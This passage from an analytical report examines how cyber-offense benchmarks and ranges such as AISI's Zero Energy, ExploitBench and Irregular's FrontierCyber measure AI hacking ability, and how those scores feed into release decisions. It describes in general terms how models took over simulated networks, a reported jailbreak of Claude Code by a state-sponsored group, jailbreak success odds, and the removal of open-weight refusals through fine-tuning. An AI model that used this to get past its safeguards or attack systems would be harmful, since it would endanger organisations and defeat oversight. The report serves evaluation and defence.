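AISI keeps the limit partly for this reason. It accepts that the limit and the simple harness understate what the models can do, because they let it still measure a horizon and compare it with earlier ones. This is sensible for tracking a trend, but the result is the horizon of a deliberately restricted agent and doesn't show what a well-funded attacker could do with the model.

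### How long a test lasts

The doubling time also gives a rough estimate of how long a test will be useful. If the best model's horizon is h today and doubles every T months, then after m months it is h·2^(m/T). The test runs out when the horizon reaches the length of its longest task, C:

h·2^(m/T) = C, so m = T·log2(C/h).

If the best model has a horizon of 1.5 hours and the longest task takes 12 hours, the horizon has to grow by a factor of 8, or three doublings, to match that task.

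| Doubling time | Basis of the estimate | Life of the test |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months | AISI, November 2025 | 24 months |
| 5.7 months | Lyptus Research, since 2024 | About 17 months |
| 4.7 months | AISI, February 2026 | About 14 months |
| 4.2 months | AISI's calculation from METR's software results | Just under 13 months |

The change in AISI's estimate between November and February shortened the expected life of such a test by ten months, although the tasks were the same.

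Adding longer tasks extends a test's useful life only a little, because that life grows with the logarithm of the longest task's length. Doubling the longest task from 12 to 24 hours adds one doubling time, or 4.7 months on the February estimate, but an expert has to work on the task for 24 hours instead of 12 to time it.

Construction time makes this worse. AISI spent five months building its range Zero Energy, long enough for the horizon to double at a doubling time of 4.7 months. If a test takes five months to build and has to last a year after that, its longest task must be about 12 times (2^(17/4.7)) as long as the horizon when work starts. With a horizon of 1.5 hours, that task would be about 18 hours long, close to the 20 hours AISI estimates a person would need to complete its range The Last Ones.

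The formula probably overestimates how long a suite stays useful. Testers need several tasks that the model often fails, so a suite gives poor estimates even before the horizon reaches the length of its longest task. Progress is also uneven, and AISI warns that its curve is neither a prediction nor a fixed law. With T = 4.7, the formula gives almost 26 months for the horizon to grow from Claude Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes to 12 hours. Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, and about eight months later AISI was reporting near-perfect results on its longest tasks. The starting point may explain some of this gap, since other models may have been better at hacking than Sonnet 4.5 when it came out. Even so, anyone who had used the formula to schedule a replacement suite would have been more than a year late.

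### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

AISI's first two ranges require planning over many steps, so they were the natural place to look for failures once models were failing few of the single challenges. Cooling Tower, which imitates an industrial control system, has only seven steps, compared with 32 in The Last Ones.

In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, in 3 of 10 attempts, but it did not complete Cooling Tower. UK AISI cautioned that this did not necessarily show a weakness against industrial equipment, because the model got stuck in the ordinary office computing part of the range. The number of steps was a poor guide to difficulty here, since Cooling Tower has seven steps and The Last Ones has 32.

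Anthropic gave AISI a newer checkpoint, or saved version, of Mythos Preview. By May, this checkpoint had solved The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. AISI concluded that a notable jump in capability does not always require a new release. The rise from 3 to 6 solves in ten attempts on The Last Ones is weak evidence for a jump, because chance alone could explain it. The first solves of Cooling Tower are better evidence.

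The published figures for GPT-5.5 on The Last Ones also differ. The first reports, repeated by the news site gentic.news, gave 2 solves in 10 attempts, while AISI's post in May gives 3 in 10 without mentioning the change. The two figures may describe different versions of the model. A caption in The Decoder calls the model in AISI's chart "GPT-5.5-Cyber", although AISI's own text calls it GPT-5.5. This explanation is unconfirmed, and AISI may instead have run or counted the attempts again. A difference of one solve in ten doesn't matter in practice, but comparisons between GPT-5.5 and another model are more reliable when both figures come from the same AISI post.

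Both ranges were easier to attack than a real company's network. In April, AISI said that they lacked active defenders and defensive tools, and that a model faced no penalty for setting off alerts, as Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* reports. AISI planned to add these features.

### ExploitBench

Models outgrew public benchmarks built on software flaws at about the same time. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it announced that the model "saturates" ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software vulnerabilities, with a score of 100%. The previous model had scored 78.5%.

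According to the security company MindFort, OpenAI removed the benchmark's six-hour time limit for both models because they finish so quickly that the limit hardly matters. If so, the change had little effect on their scores. But a slower model tested under the limit may have failed some tasks only because it ran out of time, so its score isn't directly comparable.

Astra scored 100% on the original ExploitBench but only 39.0% on a version rebuilt with vulnerabilities from the previous three months, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on the launch. It scored 42.4% on ExploitGym, a harder benchmark. noze takes the 61-point gap between the two versions of ExploitBench as a sign that the old version was exhausted.

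The gap could have at least two causes. Older vulnerabilities have had more time to appear in write-ups that a model trains on, so leaked solutions may have raised the first score. The recent vulnerabilities may also be harder to exploit. A tester could learn more by giving both versions to a model whose training ended before any of the vulnerabilities became public. If that model also does much worse on the recent ones, they are probably harder. But such a model might be too old to solve many tasks in either version.

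Rebuilding a benchmark from recent flaws can keep models from outgrowing it, but, as with live contests, it makes scores hard to compare over time. If a model scores 45% on next spring's version, it may be better than Astra, or the new vulnerabilities may be easier. Rerunning Astra on each new version would help show which, for as long as OpenAI keeps the model available.

FrontierCyber, from the security firm Irregular, includes real products among its targets. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Astra's successful runs cost much less than GPT-5.6 Sol's, assuming the same price per token. Astra also found and exploited several previously unknown vulnerabilities that Sol had missed, some of them in widely used software and mobile systems. Irregular is reporting them to those responsible for the affected products. Using real products gives a test a very high ceiling, since nobody knows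 how many flaws are left to find. It can also make a failure hard to interpret, because a product may have no exploitable flaw.

### Zero Energy

After The Last Ones, AISI built a series of harder ranges. It built the hardest so far, Zero Energy, with the American security company SpecterOps. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped to review the security design and, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*, found no complete route to the goal. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI predicted no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy.

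The imaginary company's network has three separate parts, for corporate work, managing the network and research, each with its own system of accounts and permissions. According to Help Net Security, its protections include a single system for logging in, a separate workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic and software that watches each computer for attacks. An agent starts on a machine that can reach the network but has no login details. To succeed, it has to take control of the research part and prove this by submitting a scrambled form of the chief administrator's password. AISI told the agents this goal but gave them no hints.

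AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, gives the results for three OpenAI models.

| Model | Completed runs that reached the goal | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |

The counts come from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, which adds that an unrelated infrastructure problem cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, while a typical run took almost three times as long. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) gives the model's time as just over five hours, which is the time of the fastest run.

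Both Astra models formed hypotheses about the range's hardened systems, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI says it had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges.

#### The router fault

The range's router was misconfigured, which gave the models a better start than AISI intended. An agent could make its connections look as if they came from inside the network and reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. AISI's own review had missed the fault, according to Diario TI.

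The runs therefore can't show whether either model could have broken in from outside. AISI describes the starting point as "assumed compromise", meaning that the test begins after an attacker has already got in. The models still had no login details and had to get past the internal protections. The fault was in the range itself, so GPT-5.6 Sol probably had the same advantage, but it failed every time. The fault alone therefore probably doesn't explain the Astra models' success. AISI plans to isolate the next version of the range better and to test each model from both outside and inside the network.

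#### The other caveats

AISI's technical report names many other conditions that affect how to read the result. Some made the models' work easier and some made it harder:

| Condition | Likely effect on the models' chances |
|---|---|
| Safeguards against hacking switched off | Higher than for the public versions |
| No security team, human or AI, to notice and respond | Higher |
| A group of Windows protections, including one for stored login details, switched off because it worked badly on the simulated machines | Higher |
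| No software updates from September 2026 or later | Higher |
| A single narrow goal | Higher than for an attack with several aims |
| Small network on the company's own premises, with no cloud services, real users or leftover old systems | Unclear |
| Internet access switched off | Lower |
| No human help, and room for a better harness or a larger budget | Lower |

Zero Energy's small, tidy network could have made the test easier or harder. The models had less to search through, but the network also lacked the old systems and careless users that often provide a way in. Mathur calls Zero Energy weakly defended, but AISI describes The Last Ones that way, not Zero Energy.

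AISI calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling". That is a fair description of what the models could do on this range, because better tools or a human partner could only have helped. The results don't set a minimum for attacks on real companies, where defenders might stop a model that succeeded here.

#### A range that skipped the middle

Zero Energy took five months to build, and the Astra models solved it the first time AISI used it. In the formula, the best model's horizon already exceeded the task's length on the first day, so the range had no useful life as a measure of the best models' success rate.

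The range separated old models from new ones only very coarsely. The success rate went from zero for GPT-5.6 Sol to 100% for both Astra models, with nothing in between. AISI therefore didn't learn how close Sol had come to succeeding, or how much harder a network the Astra models could have taken over. A scale of difficulty would have helped, such as several versions of the range with progressively stronger protections. If a model solved the first three versions and failed the fourth, AISI would have a much better idea of its limits. Building those versions would take more time, though some of the work could be shared between them.

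Zero Energy also shows that even a well-informed institute can struggle to forecast progress. AISI says that capabilities advanced faster in 2026 than its forecasts, which it kept revising upwards during the year, according to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*. No publicly released model had completed The Last Ones before April, and GPT-6 Astra, which completed the much harder Zero Energy range, came out only five months later.

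### When the model stays the same

The same model can also outgrow a test if it gets a larger token budget. If the larger budget multiplies the model's horizon by k, the test's useful life shrinks by T·log2(k) months, where T is the horizon's doubling time in months. AISI's earlier estimates for the best models were 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per attempt and 14 hours with 50 million. That sevenfold increase is about 2.8 doublings, so at 4.7 months per doubling, the larger budget shortens the test's life by about 13 months. This figure is rough because the 14-hour estimate exceeds the longest task in AISI's narrow suite, which is 12 hours.

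The loss is largest with the newest models. The Decoder describes a chart for The Last Ones in which older models such as GPT-4o stop making progress early in a run, while Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 climb steeply after the first million tokens. A range on which the best model completes 22 of 32 steps may therefore be closer to saturation than it looks, because the model may need only a larger token budget to complete the rest.

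A better harness has a similar effect. Cybench seemed to leave plenty of room for higher scores in Milner and colleagues' tests and almost none in Kassianik and colleagues', probably in part because of the harness. It is worth checking whether another team has already got much higher scores from the same model before concluding that a benchmark is still hard.

### What an outgrown test is still good for

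David Slater of the red-teaming company Armadin called public hacking tests "useless" by the end of 2025. He was early but broadly right about their use for finding the limits of the best models. Once Mythos Preview had completed every Cybench task, a stronger model could not score any higher. AISI, which does not sell red-teaming services, had the same problem with its private tests a few weeks later.

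The claim is too strong for other purposes. Even in 2026, Cybench clearly separated GPT-5.5 from Claude Opus 4.8 when Kassianik and colleagues limited spending per attempt. It also works for models some way behind the best ones.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are the most important example. On The Last Ones, NIST found that the open-weight Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the range in 1 of 10 attempts, while GLM-5.2, also open-weight, averaged 11 steps. The best closed models had completed the range in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts. Both open-weight models would probably have scored zero on Zero Energy, so The Last Ones, which is easier, is much better for comparing them.

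Governments also need old tests to measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. Testers count the months from when the best closed model first reached a certain score to when an open-weight model reaches it. This works only if somebody keeps running the test after the best models have outgrown it. UK AISI uses its task suite and The Last Ones for this. In 2025 it found that open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind, and it later measured a smaller gap. After Zero Energy, the National Cyber Security Centre cited a lag of 4 to 6 months when it advised organisations to revisit their risk assessments. With that lag, a test that has just become too easy for the best closed models should stay informative about open-weight ones for about another half a year.

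Cost can keep falling after the success rate reaches 100%. On Zero Energy, both Astra models succeeded in every completed run, but GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was 39% of its predecessor's and its median time was 36%. This helps defenders estimate how many attackers could afford such a run. The costs can be compared fairly because the models had the same success rate. If one model had solved only the easy tasks, its cost per solve could look low just because those tasks took less work.

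Companies can also rerun an outgrown test to check that an update has not broken anything. If a model used to solve every Cybench task and now fails a tenth of them, it may have lost some ability, it may be refusing more requests, or the harness may have stopped working. An easy test works better for this than a hard one because failures stand out when the model normally solves every task.

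## What does a high score say about real attacks?

GPT-6 Astra reached the goal on AISI's hardest range in every completed run. This shows that the model can take over one kind of network when nobody is defending it, but not how many real companies a criminal could break into with Astra or how much damage would follow. Estimating that harm from the score requires several more assumptions, and most tests check only one or two of them.

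One way to lay them out is to treat the expected harm in a year as a product:

H = N × a × p × D

The yearly harm from attacks can be estimated as N × a × p × D, where N is the number of attackers, a is the number of attempts each makes in a year, p is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and D is the average damage per success. In an invented example, 100 attackers make ten attempts each, 2% of attempts succeed and each success costs the victim $50,000, so the yearly harm is $1 million. A model that doubles the success rate raises the harm to $2 million. If the model also lets ten times as many people attack at that success rate, the harm is $20 million. A benchmark score helps estimate p for targets like those in the test, but it doesn't measure the other three factors.

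Even p may differ outside the test. A real target may be better or worse protected than the test machine, and its staff may notice the attack. The attacker might have succeeded without the model, or the model's safeguards might block the request. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, adds that agents in CTF tests have an explicit goal, while a real attacker faces much more ambiguity.

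### RAND's trial with people

Trials with people can show how much a model helps them. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) call these human uplift studies and define them as measuring AI's effect on human performance relative to a status quo. The choice of status quo matters because a new model may help someone who has only a search engine far more than someone who already uses last year's model.

RAND, an American non-profit research institute, ran such a trial on hacking for UK AISI. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted three attack chains (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*). The challenges covered network operations, attacks on operating systems, and finding and exploiting software flaws. Half of the participants could use AI models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini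 2.5 Pro, and the other half could not.

The trial generally found no statistically significant increase in how many people completed a chain when they had access to AI. On the easiest chain, access to AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants. Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI.

AI may still have made a difference. With about 78 people in each group and a completion rate near 40%, a gap would have to reach roughly 15 points to be statistically significant. The novices were only part of the sample, so the gap for them would have to be even larger. An 18-point gain could therefore be real, and a gain of that size would matter a great deal.

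AI helped novices most with the first questions in a chain. Aguirre and colleagues think it mainly gave them some basic skills, or the motivation to carry on, rather than helping with every later task. Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI than without, compared with 1.4 times for technical participants, though these differences were not significant either. The comparison also covers only people who finished, so if AI helped some weaker novices finish when they would otherwise have given up, their slow times would make the speed gain look smaller than it was.

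The models in the trial had their safeguards on, unlike those in most capability tests. Half of the participants with AI access encountered refusals, and 40% of that half had to follow up three or more times. The trial therefore measured what people could get from the products on sale.

### The same challenges without the people

In a follow-up, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's software for running its models as agents, with Sonnet and Opus 4.6. The agents solved each challenge in under an hour, and the whole set cost less than $20. The prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge, and the researchers did little except deal with unresponsive processes. People in the trial had eight hours, and hardly any finished the harder challenges.

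Both results can be true because the studies measured different things at different times. Participants in the trial used 2025 models as chatbots. They had to describe the problem, understand the advice, type the commands and work out what had gone wrong. A person who misunderstood one step could get stuck even if the model could have explained the next one. Claude Code runs the commands itself and reads the results, so the operator's lack of skill matters much less.

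The near-zero gain on the harder chains is also little evidence about later models. If hardly anyone succeeds with or without AI, the gain is close to zero, however much the model helped with individual steps. Once an agent can finish the attack alone, a novice's success rate can jump from near zero to near 100%. An expert who could already do the work would show little gain on the same measure, but might save many hours.

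RAND changed the models, the software around them and the person's role all at once, so we can't tell from the follow-up which change mattered most. Running the 2025 models in Claude Code would help separate the effects of the first two. The follow-up also included no novices. Sperisen and colleagues infer that anyone who can install Claude Code could get the same results, which is plausible for these challenges, but a new trial would have to confirm it. A real novice would also have to choose a target and recognise when the agent was stuck.

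The cost may also be slightly too low. In one case, a model saved time and money by using progress another model had already made on the same target. RAND treats this as a warning about systems whose owners have not fully cleaned up after an attack. It is also a reason to reset every machine between runs.

Despite these limits, the follow-up is strong evidence that the trial no longer describes what is available to attackers. Sperisen and colleagues say it is reasonable to assume that unskilled people can already exploit many unpatched systems or will be able to very soon. Their challenges used passive targets, so the evidence is much weaker for organisations that watch their networks and respond to attacks.

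### Choosing tasks by what they cost an attacker

Most of the public benchmarks were built from existing challenges or known flaws, but in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) started with real attacks and asked which parts AI could make cheaper. They studied more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks that Google's Threat Intelligence Group had catalogued, along with incident databases and advice from security experts.

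From this material, the team selected types of attack that are common, do serious damage and seem likely to benefit from AI. The paper mentions seven types but lists only six: phishing, malicious software, flooding a service with traffic, intercepting communications, attacking databases through web forms, and exploiting previously unknown flaws.

The team then divided the attacks into seven stages, from gathering information about the target to acting on the attacker's final goal. For each stage, it considered how much time, labour and expertise attackers need and how easily they can extend the work to many targets. It looked for bottlenecks that AI might remove.

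For example, an attack might take 100 hours, with 80 spent finding a flaw, 15 moving through the network and 5 writing emails to staff. A model that writes the emails instantly saves 5% of the work, while one that only halves the time needed to find a flaw saves 40%. A model could therefore score very well on a test of email writing and still shorten the attack only slightly. If finding the flaw later takes only five hours, moving through the network becomes the new bottleneck. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore propose updating their set of attacks over time, as statisticians update the basket of goods used to measure inflation.

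Rodriguez and colleagues worked with outside organisations to build 32 challenges around the bottlenecks, plus 18 variants, for a total of 50. In some, the agent must exploit a single flaw. In others, it must work through a simulated network or complete an operation without setting off detection software. They say existing tests had neglected evading detection and keeping access to a system after breaking in.

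An experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, limited to 30 commands per attempt, solved 12 of the 50 challenges at least once. It solved both of the trivial ones, six of the eight easy ones, four of the 28 medium ones and none of the 12 hard ones. It succeeded in 209 of 1,270 attempts. The team concluded that the model could neither carry out a complete attack nor give significant help with a high-impact one, and that AI at the time mostly helped attackers work faster and at a larger scale.

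The method is a better way to choose tasks than reusing those from old contests, but its results are still success rates. To estimate how much effort a model saves an attacker, a tester would also need to know how long people take over the same stage and how often they fail. The catalogue of misuse is also biased, because it records what attackers tried with the models they had. They may have avoided the hardest stages because those models were no use there.

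### Irregular's private tests

#### Scenarios with many steps

Irregular's CyScenarioBench tests whether a model can connect the stages of an attack. Each scenario maps the possible routes and what the attacker needs before taking each one. The simulated organisations include monitoring tools that react to the agent, and employees, some easier to trick than others. In some scenarios, the agent has to find login details in a recording of a meeting.

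A high score on single tasks may not mean a model can complete a long attack. If a model completes each step 95% of the time, it gets through 20 steps without a mistake in only about 36% of attempts (0.95^20). If it can notice a failed step and retry it once, with the same chance of success, that rises to about 95%. A test of separate steps doesn't measure this ability to recover.

A model that can do every step of an attack but can't combine them looks more dangerous on single-task tests than it is. Irregular draws the opposite conclusion, saying that these tests hide failures to connect the steps and "therefore underestimate operational risk". Irregular is more convincing on the limits of its own test. It says that simulations can't fully reproduce real defenders and staff, that it measures the build-up of errors only roughly, and that its scenarios don't yet properly cover several agents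 working together.

#### Real products

Irregular's *FrontierCyber* removes much of the simulation by using physical phones, routers, databases and other current products as targets, with as many of their normal defences as the set-up allows. Nobody plants a flaw or tells the agent where to look. Every model gets the same goal, starting point and tools, and a hidden string becomes visible only when the agent achieves the goal.

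Requiring a goal makes the test stricter than a search for bugs, because a bug may be in code that the product never runs in normal use or that an attacker can't reach. An agent can also make progress without reaching the goal. On some phones, Irregular installs an app with an unusual name that a web browser should not be able to discover. If an agent working through the browser mentions that name, it has probably got past a protection.

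Irregular compares models only when they run at the same time on the same fixed version of the whole test, because the products change and flaws become public. Some challenges deliberately use old software with a known flaw. Irregular labels these separately because they test whether a model can exploit a flaw, not whether it can discover one.

Irregular gives these results for the two OpenAI models:

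| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, challenges solved | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |
| CyScenarioBench, average success | 27% | 59% |
| Single tasks: attacks on simulated networks | 94% | 100% |
| Single tasks: finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Single tasks: avoiding detection | 51% | 52% |

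Astra is clearly the stronger model, but the difficulty labels didn't predict very well what these models would find difficult. Irregular assigns the labels before the runs, based on features such as the programming language and how closely other researchers have already examined the product. Sol did slightly better on hard challenges than on easy ones, and Astra did better on hard than on medium. The figure "39% of hard challenges" is therefore less informative than it sounds.

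Astra became much better at breaking in but hardly any better at avoiding detection, at least on these tasks. An organisation with good monitoring may therefore be better protected against real attacks than the other rows suggest.

Some of the successes also came with conditions. Astra found a flaw in a common browser and used it to run its own code, but Irregular had switched off the browser's sandbox, the barrier that keeps a compromised web page away from the rest of the computer. A real attacker would have needed a second flaw to get past the sandbox. The flaw in the latest release of a widely used open-source database was closer to a finished attack, because it let anyone who could reach a vulnerable server over the network run commands on it.

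Irregular works for the companies whose models it tests, and it ran these tests with OpenAI. Outsiders can't rerun them, because the scenarios are private and the methods that worked on real products have to stay secret until someone repairs the flaws. OpenAI has published matching figures, but they come from the same runs, so they aren't a second measurement. With FrontierCyber, unlike a private simulation, outsiders can see that the model found a real flaw when a vendor confirms and repairs it, but they still can't check how often the model failed.

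### How scores enter release decisions

AI companies don't usually set a pass mark on a benchmark. They describe a dangerous ability in words, then decide whether the evidence shows that a model has it. The Frontier Model Forum lists its members' definitions, called capability thresholds, as they stood in January 2026. In shortened form, some of them are:

| Company | What the model would have to do |
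|---|---|
| Amazon | Help a moderately skilled person find valuable new flaws and automate their exploitation, beyond what public tools allow |
| Anthropic | Significantly improve or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks |
| Google DeepMind | Help enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| Meta (first of three) | Take over a company-sized network with best-practice protection, without human help |
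| Microsoft (Critical) | Help a low-skilled person find and exploit major flaws, or help well-resourced experts carry out novel attacks on hardened targets |
| OpenAI (Critical) | Exploit unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets from a general goal |

Tests can answer some of these better than others. A range such as Zero Energy is fairly close to Meta's definition. A hacking test alone cannot settle Google DeepMind's, which also requires estimating how many attackers would use the model and what damage they would do. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that companies have not agreed on what counts as "significant" help or a well-protected system. It also notes that most thresholds concern people with little skill, although state-backed expert groups may be able to do the most harm.

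The Forum's report says a single test is unlikely to be conclusive, so companies should combine several kinds of evidence and compare the model with other available resources. It gives no formula for combining the evidence, so two companies could reach different decisions from the same scores without either breaking its own rules.

#### The "Critical" finding for Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached its Critical threshold, citing internal tests from the previous few days and expert judgement. It paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. On 1 September it decided that Astra did meet the threshold, making it OpenAI's first model at that level, and it released the model two days later.

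OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results from four public benchmarks and two internal ones. The public benchmarks were newer than CVE-Bench and OpenAI's own CTF challenges, which the company had retired because they were saturated. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which gives full marks for a flaw if at least one of five attempts succeeds. OpenAI thinks leaked knowledge may have raised the score. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled another published flaw and succeeded with that. One internal test used 22 targets that resembled parts of OpenAI's own systems and had almost no publicly known flaws. Astra broke 10 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol broke one.

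The experts' assessment matched the wording of the threshold more closely. OpenAI's staff gave Astra a browser and an operating system to attack, along with the source code, web access and up to 64 helper agents. They supervised the work for safety and checked the results, but were not allowed to offer ideas. Astra took over the browser after 29 hours, but the experts then found that this version lacked some of the protections in the public release. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the public release. On the operating system, it turned an ordinary user's access into full control within 12 hours.

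Irregular, by contrast, saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The two findings may be compatible. OpenAI may have given Astra more time and help, and the companies may mean different things by "hardened". Readers can't check this because OpenAI withholds the product names and configurations while the flaws may still be unpatched.

The first of the threshold's two alternative conditions also requires success against "many" hardened critical systems. OpenAI describes a browser and an operating system in detail, and Irregular adds several less protected products. It is a matter of judgement whether these count as "many". Erring towards a higher level seems sensible, because a level that is too high takes up the company's time and annoys some customers, while one that is too low could leave other people exposed to attacks.

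Under OpenAI's rules, the finding meant that Astra needed stronger safeguards, and the company released the model after judging those safeguards sufficient. The benchmark scores therefore helped OpenAI decide how much protection the model needed, but the release depended on whether that protection would work.

### Would the safeguards stop an attacker?

According to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*, OpenAI limited Astra at launch to defensive work such as checking code and blocked advanced uses such as writing exploits. The company planned to give trusted users more access later.

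Astra's 91.5% refusal rate in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests doesn't measure the share of attackers who would fail. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, someone who made ten attempts would have about a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. The real chance could be much lower, because OpenAI's jailbreak tests leave out the classifiers in the released product, and because ten similar attempts may all fail for the same reason. OpenAI also runs a stricter test that is closer to facing a persistent attacker, in which the model passes only if it resists every attack in a series.

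Safeguards have failed in practice. Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations* recounts Anthropic's assessment in November 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group had jailbroken Claude Code. IAPS, an American think tank, reports in *The Emergence of Autonomous Cyber Attacks* that the group turned it into a partly autonomous attack agent that needed little human direction. Safeguards are even less of an obstacle with open-weight models, because anyone with the model's files and enough skill can undo its refusals through further training, as the Frontier Model Forum notes.

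### Why low scores can reassure too much

A low score may reflect a small token budget. The Decoder reports that in Lyptus Research's study, raising the budget from 2 million to 10 million tokens increased GPT-5.3 Codex's time horizon from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. OpenAI also calls its results for Astra a lower bound.

Low scores also go out of date quickly. RAND finished its trial in January 2026 and published it at the end of May, but the follow-up describes what models could already do in April, so the trial no longer described current risk when it came out. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* similarly reports that newer models could solve some private challenges that had previously been impossible under the company's test conditions.

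An attacker may not need a high success rate either. An agent that breaks into 1% of its targets would probably score zero or one on a benchmark of forty tasks, which makes it look harmless. Against 5,000 badly maintained websites, it would succeed about 50 times. IAPS warns that hospitals and schools, which are frequent targets with little money for security, may struggle to keep up. A model that fails against a hardened browser may still be able to break into their systems.

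Actual misuse supports some of this concern. Anthropic studied actors who used AI for hacking, and the share it rated medium or high risk rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second. It also found that working across all stages of an attack no longer required the highest technical skill. The percentages depend on Anthropic's own scoring and on which actors it detected, so they can't give the total number of attackers. The findings do show that people were using models for more than the isolated tasks in most benchmarks.

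### Why high scores can alarm too much

Some high scores don't reflect an attack, because the agent remembered the answer or found an exposed flag. Even a genuine attack may have taken place under easy conditions, such as Zero Energy's lack of a security team, and a headline that reports only the success rate omits those conditions.

A model can also do impressive work that adds little to the danger. If a criminal group already has a tool that exploits a certain flaw, a model that writes another gives the group nothing new. The model adds more danger if it finds a flaw nobody knew about, or lets people who couldn't attack before do so. So the Forum's advice to compare a model with existing resources matters, and a benchmark score without a human baseline is hard to interpret as a measure of risk.

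Defenders can use the same models. OpenAI had Astra write fixes for the flaws it found during the experts' assessment, and attacks that use those flaws stop working once users install the fixes. Sperisen and colleagues point out that tests of attack alone leave out this benefit. The benefit may not cancel the danger, since many organisations install updates late, but a rising attack score doesn't by itself show that attackers are gaining on defenders.

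Sperisen and colleagues want tests in which active defenders can detect an attack and respond. They acknowledge that such tests are more complex and expensive to build, and that the results depend on the defenders' skill. Two institutes with different security teams could get quite different scores for the same model, so a more realistic test would also be harder to share.

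## Who sets the governments' tests, and should they be secret?

In November 2024, the American and British AI safety institutes published their first joint evaluation of a company's model. They had tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic released it in October. To test its hacking ability, the American institute used Cybench, while the British one combined public challenges with its own private ones. Anyone with access to the model could repeat the Cybench tests.

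Two years later, Britain still publishes its results, but the United States has moved its main hacking tests into a classified process and does not appear to have published anything from it.

### The American testing centre

The American institute is part of NIST and has always depended on agreements with companies. The first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, gave NIST access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for Congress, notes that these agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests or include every leading developer. In 2025 the government renamed the institute CAISI, and it now has agreements with five companies.

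CAISI also published evaluations of models that anyone can download. In September 2025, for example, it compared several models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American ones on hacking and other tasks. Testers don't need an agreement with the developer to run a downloadable model or write about it, so these evaluations were easier to publish than tests of an unreleased American model.

In June 2026, Hsiao relayed a report that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing on the capabilities of leading models (*Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, 2026). Hsiao's account was second-hand and relied on unnamed people, but the Associated Press confirmed in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research (*Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting*, 2026). Members of Congress had been asking since August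 why it had stopped.

The centre is now called CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The new name probably comes from an executive order of late September that directs agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". According to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the order kept the existing legal definition of AI, so the new name alone does not change what the centre tests.

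A bigger problem is the centre's weak position. It receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. A director hired in April was gone within days, the next one resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST now fills in. Two former officials told the Associated Press that a White House office had recently asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. Some think this could bring the centre more attention and money, while critics worry that the White House could alter or mute its findings to suit the industry. That worry is harder to settle now that publication has ended, because outsiders have no earlier version of a finding to compare with what officials later say.

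### What the executive order says

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It calls for a classified benchmarking process to assess the hacking ability of AI models, and for a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The order doesn't define that term any further. It divides the work as follows:

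| Task | Who does it |
|---|---|
| Build and maintain the classified tests | The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) |
| Advise them | The White House, including the National Cyber Director, and NIST |
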